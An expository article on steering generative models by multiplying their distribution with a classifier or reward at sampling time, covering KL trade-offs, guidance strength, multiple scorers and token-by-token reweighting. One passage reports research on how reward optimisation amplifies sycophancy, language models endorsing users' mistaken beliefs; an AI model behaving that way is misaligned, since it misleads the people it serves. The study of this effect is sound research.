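# Combining a generative model with scorers at sampling time, and how this distorts the model's distribution

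## What is a product of a generative model and a scorer?

A generative model is a program that has learned from examples, such as sentences, photographs or molecules, to produce new ones at random. It produces some outputs often and most almost never, so it amounts to a probability distribution over everything it could produce. Its users often want a further property that the training did not single out, such as text without abuse or a molecule that binds tightly to a chosen protein. They can retrain the model, or leave it unchanged and add a scorer, a separate function that rates an output for the property. The ratings then steer sampling, the stage at which the model produces its outputs.

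Mathematically, this second route means multiplying the model's probability for each possible output by a weight from the scorer, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. The new distribution is called the product distribution. Many steering methods aim to sample from it, but few do so exactly.

### The prior and the scorer

The trained model, before any scorer comes in, is the prior, written p(x), where x stands for one complete output. For text, the prior works token by token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, a language model supplies a probability for each possible next token, including a special one that ends the text. A program draws one token, appends it and goes round again until the end token comes up. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities along the way:

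p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Many image models work by removing noise instead. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) introduced these diffusion models. A forward process repeatedly adds a little random noise to a training image until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse one small step. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the learned reversal many times. Each time, it draws from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread come from the network. Flow models are closely related and carry noise to a finished image along a learned velocity field. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) lists molecular design and protein structure prediction among the current uses of diffusion and flow models.

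Halfway through sampling, a language model has produced the first half of a text, while a diffusion model has a noisy version of the whole image. Many scorers make sense only for finished outputs, and much of the difficulty of steering comes from having to score unfinished ones.

The simplest scorer returns 1 or 0 for a yes/no check, such as whether a program compiles. A classifier returns a probability s(x), such as the probability that a reader would find a text polite. A reward r(x) can be any number, with higher meaning better, such as a prediction of how much people will like a picture or how strongly a molecule binds. Rewards can be negative but probabilities can't, so a reward enters the multiplication as exp(λr(x)), which is always positive.

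### Multiplying and renormalising

For a check or a classifier, the product distribution is

q(x) = p(x)s(x) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y)s(y),

where the sum runs over every complete output y. For a reward, exp(λr(x)) takes the place of s(x) in both formulas. Z is the normalising constant: the average weight that the scorer gives to the prior's outputs.

Suppose a chatbot has only two possible replies, A and B, and its prior gives each a probability of 0.5. A classifier estimates that a randomly chosen reader would find A polite with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Multiplying the prior by these scores gives 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B. These sum to Z = 0.5, and dividing by Z gives final probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the classifier had returned 0.09 and 0.01, Z would have been ten times smaller and the normalized product would have been the same. Only the ratios between scores matter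 (for a reward, only the differences), so a scorer that overestimates every output by the same factor does not distort the product.

The sum for Z is easy to compute with two replies, but with real text it runs over too many sequences to list. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that exact sampling from the product is generally intractable even when sampling from the prior and running the scorer take little compute.

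The product is most concrete when the scorer is a yes/no check. Rejection sampling draws outputs from the prior and discards those that fail the check until one passes. The accepted outputs follow the product distribution exactly, so if the prior made one valid program three times as likely as another, it stays three times as likely. As Loula and colleagues note, Z is then the acceptance rate, and each accepted output takes 1/Z draws on average. If one program in a thousand passes the check, the sampler needs an average of a thousand draws per accepted program, which is why people look for faster samplers.

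With a classifier, the product is Bayes' rule. Write y for "the output has the property". Then

p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x) / p(y),

and if s(x) equals p(y | x), the right-hand side is the product distribution and Z is p(y), the share of the prior's outputs that have the property. Steering then yields the outputs that the prior would have produced, restricted to those with the property. A calibrated classifier, one whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies, gets most of the way there. Among all the outputs that it scores at 0.8, the property holds for 80 per cent, and that is enough for the product to give the whole group its correct total probability. Within the group the product keeps the prior's proportions, though some members may deserve more than others. In the extreme case a classifier returns the same base rate for every output. It is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying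 by it changes nothing.

Practitioners usually raise the classifier's output to a power w, called the strength, so that the weight becomes s(x)^w. At w = 0 the scorer has no effect. At w = 2 in the chatbot example, the probability of A rises from 0.9 to about 0.988. For a reward, λ sets the strength, and it is equivalent to w when the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability. The product can be read as Bayes' rule only when the strength is 1.

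The image experiments in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) show why people use exponents above 1 anyway. With an exponent of 1, the classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50 per cent on the finished images, but they did not look like that class to the eye. Raising the exponent to 10 increased precision (how realistic the images are) from 0.56 to 0.76 but reduced recall (how much of the real variety they cover) from 0.65 to 0.44. The sampler was approximate, so these figures mix the effect of the exponent with the sampler's own errors.

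### What the reward form optimises

The exponential in the reward form may look arbitrary. It follows from a trade-off between high reward and staying close to the prior, and stating the trade-off takes a measure of closeness. The usual one is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence):

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ).

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. For the chatbot, q is (0.9, 0.1) and p is (0.5, 0.5), so KL(q‖p) = 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions can change the divergence, and here KL(p‖q) is about 0.51 nats. The divergence is infinite if the first distribution gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under the second.

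Now let m be any distribution over outputs that one might sample from, and let q be the product p(x)exp(λr(x))/Z. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives the proof in a few lines. Writing out the divergence of m from q, and splitting the logarithm, yields

KL(m‖q) = KL(m‖p) − λ · E_m[r] + log Z,

where E_m[r] is the average reward under m. Rearranging and dividing by λ gives

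E_m[r] − KL(m‖p)/λ = ( log Z − KL(m‖q) ) / λ.

The left side is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. On the right side, log Z does not depend on m, and KL(m‖q) reaches its minimum of zero only when m = q, so the product distribution q is the unique optimum. A larger λ reduces the penalty and gives the reward more influence.

We can check this with the chatbot example, using a reward of 1 for A, a reward of 0 for B, and λ = 2. The product puts a probability of 0.88 on A, and its trade-off value is 0.717. Always answering A earns the full reward but has a larger penalty for distance from the prior, so its value is 0.653. Staying with the prior gives 0.5.

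The same product appears in the standard way to fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which developers train the model to raise a reward and subtract a KL penalty for drifting from the original. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this training minimises the divergence from the product of the pretrained model and the exponentiated reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof with a penalty coefficient β, which makes the strength 1/β. Fine-tuning and steering at sampling time therefore have the same target, and a bad reward makes it a bad target for both. Fine-tuning can still miss the target if the network fails to learn it, and steering can miss it if the sampler fails to draw from it.

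### "And" rather than "or"

The more familiar way to combine two distributions is a mixture, which is a weighted average of their probabilities. Sampling from a mixture means picking one of the distributions at random, according to the weights, and drawing the output from it. An output can be likely under a mixture when only one of the distributions gives it high probability, so a mixture behaves like "or". A product behaves like "and", because a low value from either factor lowers the result and a zero excludes the output.

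Suppose a model mostly writes fluent text, whether polite or rude, and a scorer rates only how polite the text is. The scorer's column below shows its ratings, rescaled to sum to one.

| Output | Model | Scorer | Equal mixture | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and polite | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Fluent and rude | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Garbled and polite | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
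| Garbled and rude | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Half of the mixture's outputs fail one of the two criteria, while 92 per cent of the product's outputs meet both, even though each factor alone rates another output at least as highly as the one that meets both.

This sharpening was the original motivation for multiplying models. In *Products of Experts*, Hinton (1999) proposed building a model from many "experts", each of which enforces one constraint (in a sentence, one expert might check that the tenses agree), and multiplying their probabilities. A footnote in his *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002) adds that an expert need only return a positive number, not a probability, so a reward model can serve as one. Hinton trained his experts together. Steering a finished model with a finished scorer is closer to the older work he credited on logarithmic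 opinion pools, which looked for the best weights for multiplying separately trained experts. For diffusion models, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues described multiplying the learned distribution by a second function, and used this to fill in missing parts of images. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) cited Hinton, multiplied an image prior by an off-the-shelf classifier, and found that separate step sizes for the two factors worked better than a shared one. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steering a language model of 345 million parameters with classifiers of about a thousand parameters. Classifier guidance, the method behind the 2021 image experiments, adds the gradient of a classifier at each denoising step.

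### Three causes of change

The outputs of a steered model can differ from those of the prior for three reasons. The first is the intended shift, from the prior to its product with a correct scorer. The second is scorer error, the shift from that product to the product with the scorer actually used. The third is sampler error, the difference between this second product and the distribution the sampling procedure actually draws from. One can't simply add the three shifts in nats because, as Lu notes, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

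"Correct" is easy to define for a check or a classifier, where the property either holds or has some true probability of holding. For a reward, it depends on what the reward represents. A laboratory can measure binding strength, but the standard for scoring how much people like a picture is looser.

Combining a model with a scorer changes the model's output distribution even when nothing goes wrong. In the table above, rude but fluent text falls from 48 per cent of outputs to 4, which is the change the user asked for.

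Sampler error can occur, for example, when a sampler checks code only one token ahead. It can choose an opening that is valid so far but has only poor continuations, so it produces bad programs more often than the product would. Loula and colleagues describe this failure for token-by-token methods in general.

A scorer can be wrong, as when an image classifier is confident about a picture in which no person would recognise anything. Nguyen and colleagues warn of such "fooling" images when the prior is weak or absent. The product gives these images more weight than it would with a correct classifier.

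Samples that score very high but look wrong can come from a bad reward or from the sampler, and the outputs alone may not show which. Earlier work often blamed the complexity of neural reward models. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that a common approximation in guidance produces such samples even with a simple quadratic reward and a bell-shaped prior, where the exact product is known and well behaved. Repairing the reward model would not help in that case, because the sampler causes the error.

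## How does the product differ from the prior when everything is computed exactly?

If the scorer is right about every output and the sampler draws exactly from the product distribution, any difference from the prior is the intended shift. That shift can replace most of what the prior would produce, and it can also change properties that the scorer does not rate.

### The effect of strength

Take a prior with two kinds of output. Kind A makes up 90 per cent of them, and each A scores 0.5. Kind B makes up the other 10 per cent and scores 0.9. At strength w, B's share of the product is

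0.1 · 0.9^w / (0.1 · 0.9^w + 0.9 · 0.5^w).

The odds start at 1 to 9 against B, and each unit of strength multiplies them by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

| Strength w | Share of B | Average score | KL from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.540 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.715 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.890 | 2.13 |

At w = 1, kind A still supplies five outputs in six, because its ninefold advantage in the prior outweighs a score that is a little over half of B's. The two kinds draw level at w ≈ 3.7. By w = 10, A has almost disappeared, although an A has an even chance of having the property that the user asked for. (Strength makes no difference to a yes/no check, since 1 and 0 stay the same at any power.)

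### What a power above one means

Let s(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen reader finds x polite. The product at w = 1 is then the distribution we get by drawing outputs from the prior, showing each to one randomly chosen reader, and keeping those the reader calls polite. This is Bayesian conditioning on one reader's approval. Kind B makes up 16.7 per cent of the kept outputs. The average score of all the kept outputs is only 0.567, so a second randomly chosen reader would reject 43 per cent of them.

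The gap can be wider when the property is rare. For example, half of an image model's images might show nothing recognisable, while the other half cover a thousand classes evenly. If the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes for each unrecognisable image, each of these images scores 0.001 for "goldfish". Images of goldfish make up 0.0005 of the total and score 1. At w = 1, the unrecognisable images have a total weight of 0.5 × 0.001 and the goldfish have the same weight, 0.0005 × 1, so half of the product is still unrecognisable. At w = 2, the unrecognisable share falls to 0.1 per cent. Something like this may have contributed to the unconvincing images at an exponent of 1 in the 2021 experiments, but the sampler there was approximate, so we can't tell how much.

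When w is a whole number above 1, the product can also be interpreted as exact conditioning, but on a stricter event than the original property. Filtering at w = 4 is equivalent to showing each output to four independently chosen readers and keeping it only if all four approve. This interpretation only holds if judgements vary from reader to reader. If the classifier is instead uncertain about a single fact, such as whether a particular author wrote the text, w = 1 is the only Bayesian answer, and using w = 4 counts the same evidence four times.

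People who raise the power w usually want nearly every output to have the property, and don't much mind if the proportions among the outputs change. The product does this efficiently. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) points out that, among all distributions with a given average reward, the product has the smallest KL divergence from the prior. This is because the product optimises a trade-off between reward and divergence, and a distribution with the same average reward but a smaller divergence would achieve a better trade-off, contradicting the product's optimality. For a classifier the reward is log s(x), so choosing w amounts to choosing an average log-score and reaching it with the smallest possible KL divergence from the prior.

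Karczewski and colleagues compared products with an alternative on MolGPT, a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. They trained one version to approximate products, and three others to accept a requested value of one property each, such as how readily the molecule dissolves in fat. At the same average property value, the three others had a higher KL divergence than the first version. The first version had this advantage even though it was inexact, with a divergence from its target product about half that of the unsteered model.

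### Properties that nobody scored

The reward form shows how everything else moves. Write q_λ for the product at strength λ, and E_λ, Cov_λ and Var_λ for averages, covariances and variances under it. Then

log q_λ(x) = log p(x) + λr(x) − log Z(λ).

The derivative of log Z(λ) with respect to λ is E_λ[r], because differentiating Z = Σ p(x)exp(λr(x)) brings down a factor r(x) in each term. So log q_λ(x) changes at the rate r(x) − E_λ[r]: an output gains probability while its reward is above the current average and loses it once the average has overtaken it. Now let f be any numerical feature of an output, such as its length. Multiplying the rate by f(x)q_λ(x) and summing over all outputs gives

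dE_λ[f]/dλ = E_λ[ f · (r − E_λ[r]) ] = Cov_λ(f, r).

A feature's average therefore changes whenever the feature correlates with the reward, even if no scorer measures that feature. If f is the reward itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so the average reward can't fall as λ rises. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same calculus to a path from a true reward to a fitted one and obtains a covariance between the true reward and the reward error.

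Suppose a chatbot's replies average 200 words with a standard deviation of 80, the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and length and reward have a correlation of 0.3. The covariance is 0.3 × 80 × 1 = 24, so the average length initially rises at a rate of 24 words per unit of λ. If length and reward are jointly normal, the covariance is the same at every λ, and the average reply has 296 words at λ = 4. This can happen even if the scorer doesn't reward length itself, because longer replies may contain more of what it does reward. The same can be true of a formal style or a topic on which the prior writes well.

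The covariance usually changes along the way, because it belongs to the current product and not to the prior. In the A/B example, where the reward is log s(x), B's share rises at 0.053 per unit of strength at w = 0, at 0.147 when the two kinds are level, and at 0.014 at w = 10. To get the whole movement from the prior in one step, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use an exact formula:

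E_λ[f] − E₀[f] = Cov₀( f, exp(λr) ) / Z(λ).

They apply it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Let f be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. The change in the share of endorsing replies is then

P₁ · P₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(λ),

where P₁ and P₀ are the prior's shares of endorsing and other replies, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(λr) within each group. If the prior almost never endorses the belief, P₁P₀ is close to zero and so is the shift, at least while the gap in rewards is moderate. Shapira and colleagues report that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments, and that they caused drift in every configuration.

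Whether such a feature rises or falls can depend on the strength, λ. Shapira and colleagues prove that a few endorsing replies with very high rewards can reverse the direction. Suppose half of the prior's replies correct the user and each has a reward of 1. Of the endorsing half, 90 per cent have a reward of 0 and 10 per cent a reward of 3, so the endorsing replies average only 0.3. At λ = 0.5 the endorsing share falls from 50 to 45 per cent. At λ = 2 it rises to 85 per cent, because the exponential makes the few replies with a reward of 3 outweigh all the others. A trial at λ = 0.5 would therefore be misleading about the direction of the change at λ = 2.

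Scoring a feature as well can keep its average unchanged. In the length example, subtracting 0.00375 points of reward per word brings the covariance between reward and length to zero (24/80² = 0.00375), and the average stays at 200 words. This gives up 9 per cent of the gain in reward, which is the square of the correlation between reward and length. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty of this kind for agreement. Of all the distributions that do not increase sycophancy, the one produced by their penalty is the closest in KL to the uncorrected product.

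### Distance from the prior and loss of variety

The distance from the prior follows from the same derivatives. Substituting the formula for q_λ into the KL divergence gives

KL(q_λ‖p) = λE_λ[r] − log Z(λ).

Differentiating the first term gives E_λ[r] + λVar_λ(r), and differentiating log Z(λ) gives E_λ[r]. The E_λ[r] terms cancel, so the divergence grows at the rate λVar_λ(r). For small λ, the divergence is about λ²Var₀(r)/2 and the gain in average reward is about λVar₀(r), so doubling λ roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version, in which the divergence between the products of two different rewards is, for small λ, λ²/2 times the variance of the difference between the rewards.

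A yes/no check that accepts a share Z of the prior's outputs gives a divergence of log(1/Z), which helps in interpreting the divergence for other scorers. At λ = 1, the chatbot with bell-shaped rewards is 0.5 nats from its prior, the same divergence as for a check that accepts 61 per cent of replies. At λ = 4 it is 8 nats away, the same as for a check that accepts one reply in 3,000.

If the reward has a maximum, the divergence levels off as λ grows. The product concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the prior can produce, as Mattar and Freedman (2026) note in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*. The variance of the reward therefore shrinks. In the A/B example, the divergence has a ceiling of log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, its value for a sampler that returns only B. If a single text has the highest reward, the sampler returns that text every time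 in the limit of large λ.

Steering can increase variety before reducing it. Entropy, the average of −log q(x), is a standard measure of variety. If we count only the two kinds, A and B, the entropy is 0.33 nats under the prior, 0.69 at w = 4 and 0.12 at w = 10. Moderate steering towards a rare kind evens out the proportions before stronger steering makes them lopsided again.

Karczewski and colleagues steered an image model towards high scores from an aesthetic predictor and measured realism by the share of outputs that resemble real photographs of the same class. Strong steering raised the aesthetic scores but reduced realism. They could estimate the exact product, by reweighting unsteered images, only up to a moderate steering strength, and their sampler agreed with the estimate in that range. At higher strengths, the loss of realism may come from the product or from the sampler. A slower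 sampler kept more realism at the same aesthetic score, which suggests that the sampler causes at least some of the loss.

### How far the prior protects

An output with p(x) = 0 stays at zero under every scorer and every strength. Few outputs get this protection, however. A language model usually gives every token some probability at every step, so even a garbled string has a positive one (unless the sampling program discards the least likely tokens first). For such outputs, protection is a matter of degree. Comparing two outputs x and y,

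log( q(x)/q(y) ) = log( p(x)/p(y) ) + λ( r(x) − r(y) ).

If the prior makes x a million times less likely than y, the first term on the right is −13.8. For the product to make them equally likely, x needs a reward advantage of 13.8 at λ = 1, but only 1.38 at λ = 10. Classifier scores can close the same gap at a small w. If x scores 1 and y scores 0.001, the two become equally likely at w = 2, because squaring the score ratio of 1,000 gives a million.

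The number of unlikely outputs matters as well as their individual probabilities. A garbled text may be a million times less likely than a well-written one, but if there are a million times as many garbled texts, the two groups have the same total probability under the prior. High scores can then make the unlikely outputs dominate the product, and a mistaken high score raises an output's probability as much as a deserved one.

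### Several scorers multiplied together

A user may want text that is both polite and about sport, and the obvious target is

q(x) = p(x)s₁(x)s₂(x) / Z.

Bayes' rule for two properties y₁ and y₂ is slightly different:

p(x | y₁, y₂) ∝ p(x) · p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁).

The product's last factor is p(y₂ | x) instead of p(y₂ | x, y₁). These factors are equal if the properties are conditionally independent, meaning that once the output is fixed, learning that the first property holds doesn't change the probability of the second. This condition applies to each output separately, so it could hold even if most of the prior's texts about sport were rude. Two yes/no checks always satisfy it, because the output alone determines both answers.

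The condition fails when two judgements share a source. Suppose 60 per cent of readers call one text polite and those same readers call it kind, while for a second text the figure is 90 per cent. If the goal is text that a reader finds both polite and kind, the correct factor in favour of the second is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, but multiplying the scores gives 0.81/0.36 = 2.25. This double counting is most extreme when a scorer is multiplied by a copy of itself, which is the same as setting w = 2. In the A/B example, duplicating the scorer raises B's share from 0.167 to 0.265, although the copy adds no information.

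The product can also count the prior twice. If two image models have learned p(x | c₁) and p(x | c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are concepts, each distribution already contains the prior p(x) as a factor, so their product contains p(x)². Dividing by p(x) leaves the prior times one factor per concept.

Giving two identical scorers an exponent of one half each removes the double counting, but the same exponents would be too weak for two independent scorers, so the right weights depend on how much the scorers overlap. Sargood and colleagues' method, MARTINI, fits the weights from data when several scorers that need little compute all approximate one reward that needs much more. In their image experiments, four common scorers approximated a larger model that judged whether an image matched its prompt. They estimated the divergence between the product with the larger model's reward and the product with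 each weighted combination of scorers. They did this without running a steering method, so the figures contain no error from steering. Across seven pairs of image class and prompt, the divergence was 0.436 for equal weights, 0.466 for weights fitted to 32 numerical ratings, and 0.423 for weights fitted to 128 rankings. Fitting made little difference on this measure but helped more with the steered images, whose distance from the target samples fell from 0.060 with equal weights to 0.032 with ratings and 0.037 with rankings.

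### When the scorers conflict

Two properties may each be common but rarely occur together. If each of two checks accepts 10 per cent of the prior's outputs, the share that passes both can be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent. If 0.1 per cent pass both, the exact product, whose outputs all pass both checks, is 6.9 nats from the prior, compared with 2.3 nats for either check alone.

Graded scorers don't give this guarantee. In the next example, two scorers conflict, and only one output in a thousand does well on both.

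| Kind of output | Prior | First score | Second score | Product, w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First property only | 0.450 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.380 | 0.034 | <0.001 |
| Second property only | 0.450 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.380 | 0.034 | <0.001 |
| A little of each | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.232 | 0.441 | 0.001 |
| Both | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.491 | 0.999 |

At w = 1, 76 per cent of the product has one property and lacks the other. This happens even with exact sampling and accurate scorers, because the overlap is so rare in the prior that scores of this size are too small to outweigh its rarity. At w = 4, outputs with a little of each property make up 44 per cent. The overlap dominates only at high strength, where nearly every output comes from a region that made up a thousandth of the prior.

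This kind of interference has been reported in text generation with several requested attributes. In *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked models for a sentiment, a topic and an absence of toxicity at once, and checked the results with separate classifiers. GeDi, which reweights each next token by how well it fits the requested attribute, scored 75.7 per cent on topic when asked only for business text. Adding negative sentiment and non-toxicity left that score unchanged, but with positive sentiment instead of negative it fell to 54.3. Contrastive Prefix, which steers with learned vectors placed before the text and has no scorer, fell from 93.5 to 79.2 with negative sentiment and to 41.7 with positive.

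Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the subject matter: cheerful business text is rare because business news is often bad. They plotted texts by their learned representations and found that some pairs of attributes overlap only in the sparse outer regions of each, and that averaging the centres of the two groups can miss the overlap. Their method, which searches for the overlap among training examples, scored 91.7 for business and 87.6 for positive sentiment in the same combination. A language model could therefore produce suitable texts, and rarity alone does not explain the other systems' low scores. Neither system samples exactly from a product, so the figures don't measure the intended shift.

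In image generation, researchers call the corresponding failure concept dominance. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TILT*, gave the image model SDXL prompts that named an animal and an object, and a significant portion of the images showed only one of the two. They attribute this to overlap in what the model has learned: a picture of a cat alone fits "a cat" very well, and the model also gives it a fair probability under "a cat and a clock". Their remedy is another product. The prior is the model's distribution for the full prompt C, and the reward is

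R(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ log( p(x | C) / p(x | cᵢ) ),

where the cᵢ are the single concepts and the weights wᵢ sum to one. An image has a low reward if one concept explains it better than the whole prompt does. By Bayes' rule, and up to a constant, R is the evidence for each concept separately plus the term log( p(C | x) / Πᵢ p(cᵢ | x) ). This last term measures the failure of conditional independence. It is zero when the concepts are independent given the image, and a plain product of one scorer per concept omits it.

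On a standard set of short prompts, TILT scored 0.519 for agreement between image and text, compared with 0.393 for SDXL's ordinary guidance. SuperDiff, a method for sampling from products and mixtures of diffusion models, scored 0.159. But CFG++, a general change to the guidance rule that does not treat the concepts separately, scored 0.507, so most of the improvement may have little to do with interference between concepts. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper lists plain SDXL at 0.483. On harder prompts, other methods beat TILT on agreement with the text in three of four categories, though TILT had the highest scores in all four on a measure of human preference.

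## What do methods that reweight text one token at a time sample from?

A language model produces text one token at a time, so the easiest place to apply a scorer is at each token. Write h for the text so far, v for a possible next token and hv for the text with v appended. A steered sampler draws v from

q(v | h) = p(v | h) g(hv) / z(h), with z(h) = Σ p(u | h) g(hu),

where g is a score for unfinished text and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The denominator z(h) is the normaliser for that step. This rule generates complete texts from a local product, so called because it renormalises at every token. The product distribution renormalises only once, over complete texts. The two usually differ, even if the scorer rates every complete text correctly.

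### Three binary digits

The simplest g is a mask for a yes/no check. It is 1 if some continuation of hv passes the check and 0 if none does. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The prior writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and the check requires exactly one 1. The texts 001, 010 and 100 pass. The prior gives each 1/8, so the product gives each 1/3.

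With the mask, both first digits can still lead to a valid text, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. If the first digit is 1, the other two must be 0, so the text 100 has probability 1/2. If the first digit is 0, two valid texts remain, and they share the other 1/2.

| Text | Correct probability | Normalisers at the three steps | Their product | Local probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/3 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
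| 010 | 1/3 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Multiplying the sampling rule along a valid text x gives p(x) divided by the product of its normalisers. The correct probability is p(x)/Z, so

local probability / correct probability = Z / (z₁ · z₂ · … · zₙ).

Here Z is 3/8. The ratio is 1.5 for 100 and 0.75 for the other two texts, which matches the table. A text gains probability when its normalisers are small, meaning that a sample from the prior would probably have broken the rule at some step. Rejection sampling would discard most texts with such an opening, but the mask prevents the failures and leaves the opening as likely as it was under the prior.

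The error can be much larger than in this example. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses texts of five binary digits, of which only 00000 and the sixteen that begin with 1 are valid. The correct probability of 00000 is 1/17, but the mask raises it to 1/2. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an English example in which no word may exceed five characters. A sampler can get as far as "a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then almost every likely continuation is forbidden. The normaliser at that step is tiny, and methods that correct the bias, such as sequential Monte Carlo, use it to detect the dead end.

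### The score that removes the error

The value function V(h) is the average final score of the texts that the prior would produce if it continued from h. For a yes/no check, it is the probability that the finished text passes. V equals Z before the first token and s(x) on a complete text. Averaging over the next token is the first step of averaging over all continuations, so

V(h) = Σ p(v | h) V(hv).

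If g = V, the normaliser z(h) is therefore V(h), and the sampler draws v with probability p(v | h)V(hv)/V(h). When we multiply these probabilities over a complete text, each V in a numerator cancels the same V in the next denominator, leaving p(x)s(x)/Z, the exact product. For a reward, the same argument works with exp(λr(x)) in place of s(x).

In the three-digit example, V is 1/2 after a first 0 and 1/4 after a first 1, so the sampler starts with 0 with probability 2/3. After a first 0, V is 1/2 for either second digit, so each of the three valid texts has probability 1/3. Özgü and colleagues derive the same correction for grammars, where the ideal factor for each token is the probability that the model's own continuation will be grammatical. Computing this probability exactly for a real language model is intractable for the same reason as computing Z.

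A related problem, called label bias, occurs in older models that label the words of a sentence. *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (Andor, Alberti and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with two sentences. The words "a b c" should get the labels A B C, and "a b e" should get A D E, so the right label for b depends on the word after it. A model that normalises at each label and receives only the words so far has to divide its probability between B and D, so its probabilities for the two correct answers can't add up to more than 1. After a wrong choice, the probabilities for the next label still sum to 1, so a poor fit with the next word does not count against the sequence. A model that normalises once over whole sequences can give both answers a probability close to 1.

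The local model can solve this example if it sees k further words of input, but it fails again if b is repeated k + 1 times. In Andor and colleagues' parsing experiments, removing this lookahead lowered a locally normalised model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but lowered a globally normalised model's accuracy very little.

Their theorem concerns models that label a given input, and they note that results can be quite different for models of whole texts. Steered text generation uses a model of whole texts. The sampler that uses V normalises at every token and still draws from the global product, so the obstacle here is computing V.

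### Learning to score unfinished text

A scorer trained only on complete texts does not give us V, because it scores an unfinished text as if it were finished. Suppose we apply the check "exactly one 1" to the opening digits. An opening 0 fails because it has no 1 yet, and an opening 1 passes, so the sampler writes 100 every time. The check is correct for every complete text, so this is entirely sampler error.

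*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) instead trained a classifier on prefixes. It used every prefix of a text with a known label, such as formal or informal, as a separate training example with the label of the whole text. The classifier thus learns to predict whether the finished text will have the property, and its prediction serves as g. To save computation, FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens most likely under the prior.

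In the cleanest test of FUDGE, the program was given the first line of a Shakespeare couplet and had to write a second line that kept the metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. A rule-based checker judged the results. The unsteered model, GPT-2 Medium, never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21 per cent of the time, and FUDGE 44 per cent. The exact product would have succeeded every time, so the classifiers still differed considerably from V.

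One reason may be that Yang and Klein multiplied three separate predictions, for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. Yes/no properties are always independent given the complete text, but they may be dependent given only its opening. For example, if we split "exactly one 1" into "at least one 1" and "at most one 1" and multiply the exact value functions of the two checks, the probability of 100 is 4/13 instead of 1/3.

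The source of the classifier's training texts also matters. For the couplets, Yang and Klein used ten million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium itself, so the classifier learned how that model tends to continue. Suppose instead that a classifier for the three digits is trained on texts from a source where each digit is 1 with probability 0.1. It learns that a text has exactly one 1 with probability 0.18 after a first 0 and 0.81 after a first 1. Steering the original prior with this classifier gives 100 a probability of 0.82. The labels and predictions are correct for that source, but the predictions average over its continuations instead of those of the original prior.

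GeDi has this difficulty when its training texts differ from the prior's. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021), in *GeDi*, trained a language model on labelled texts, with a code in front of each text to indicate its class. By Bayes' rule, and with equally common classes, the probability that hv belongs to the desired class c rather than the opposite class c̄ is

P(c | hv) = P(hv | c) / ( P(hv | c) + P(hv | c̄) ).

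The sampler multiplies p(v | h) by P(c | hv) raised to a power above 1. If the class-conditional model is perfect, P(c | hv) is the share of training texts beginning with hv that belong to class c. If the model was trained on film reviews, this share averages over the ways film reviews continue, even when the sampler uses it to steer the text of a novel.

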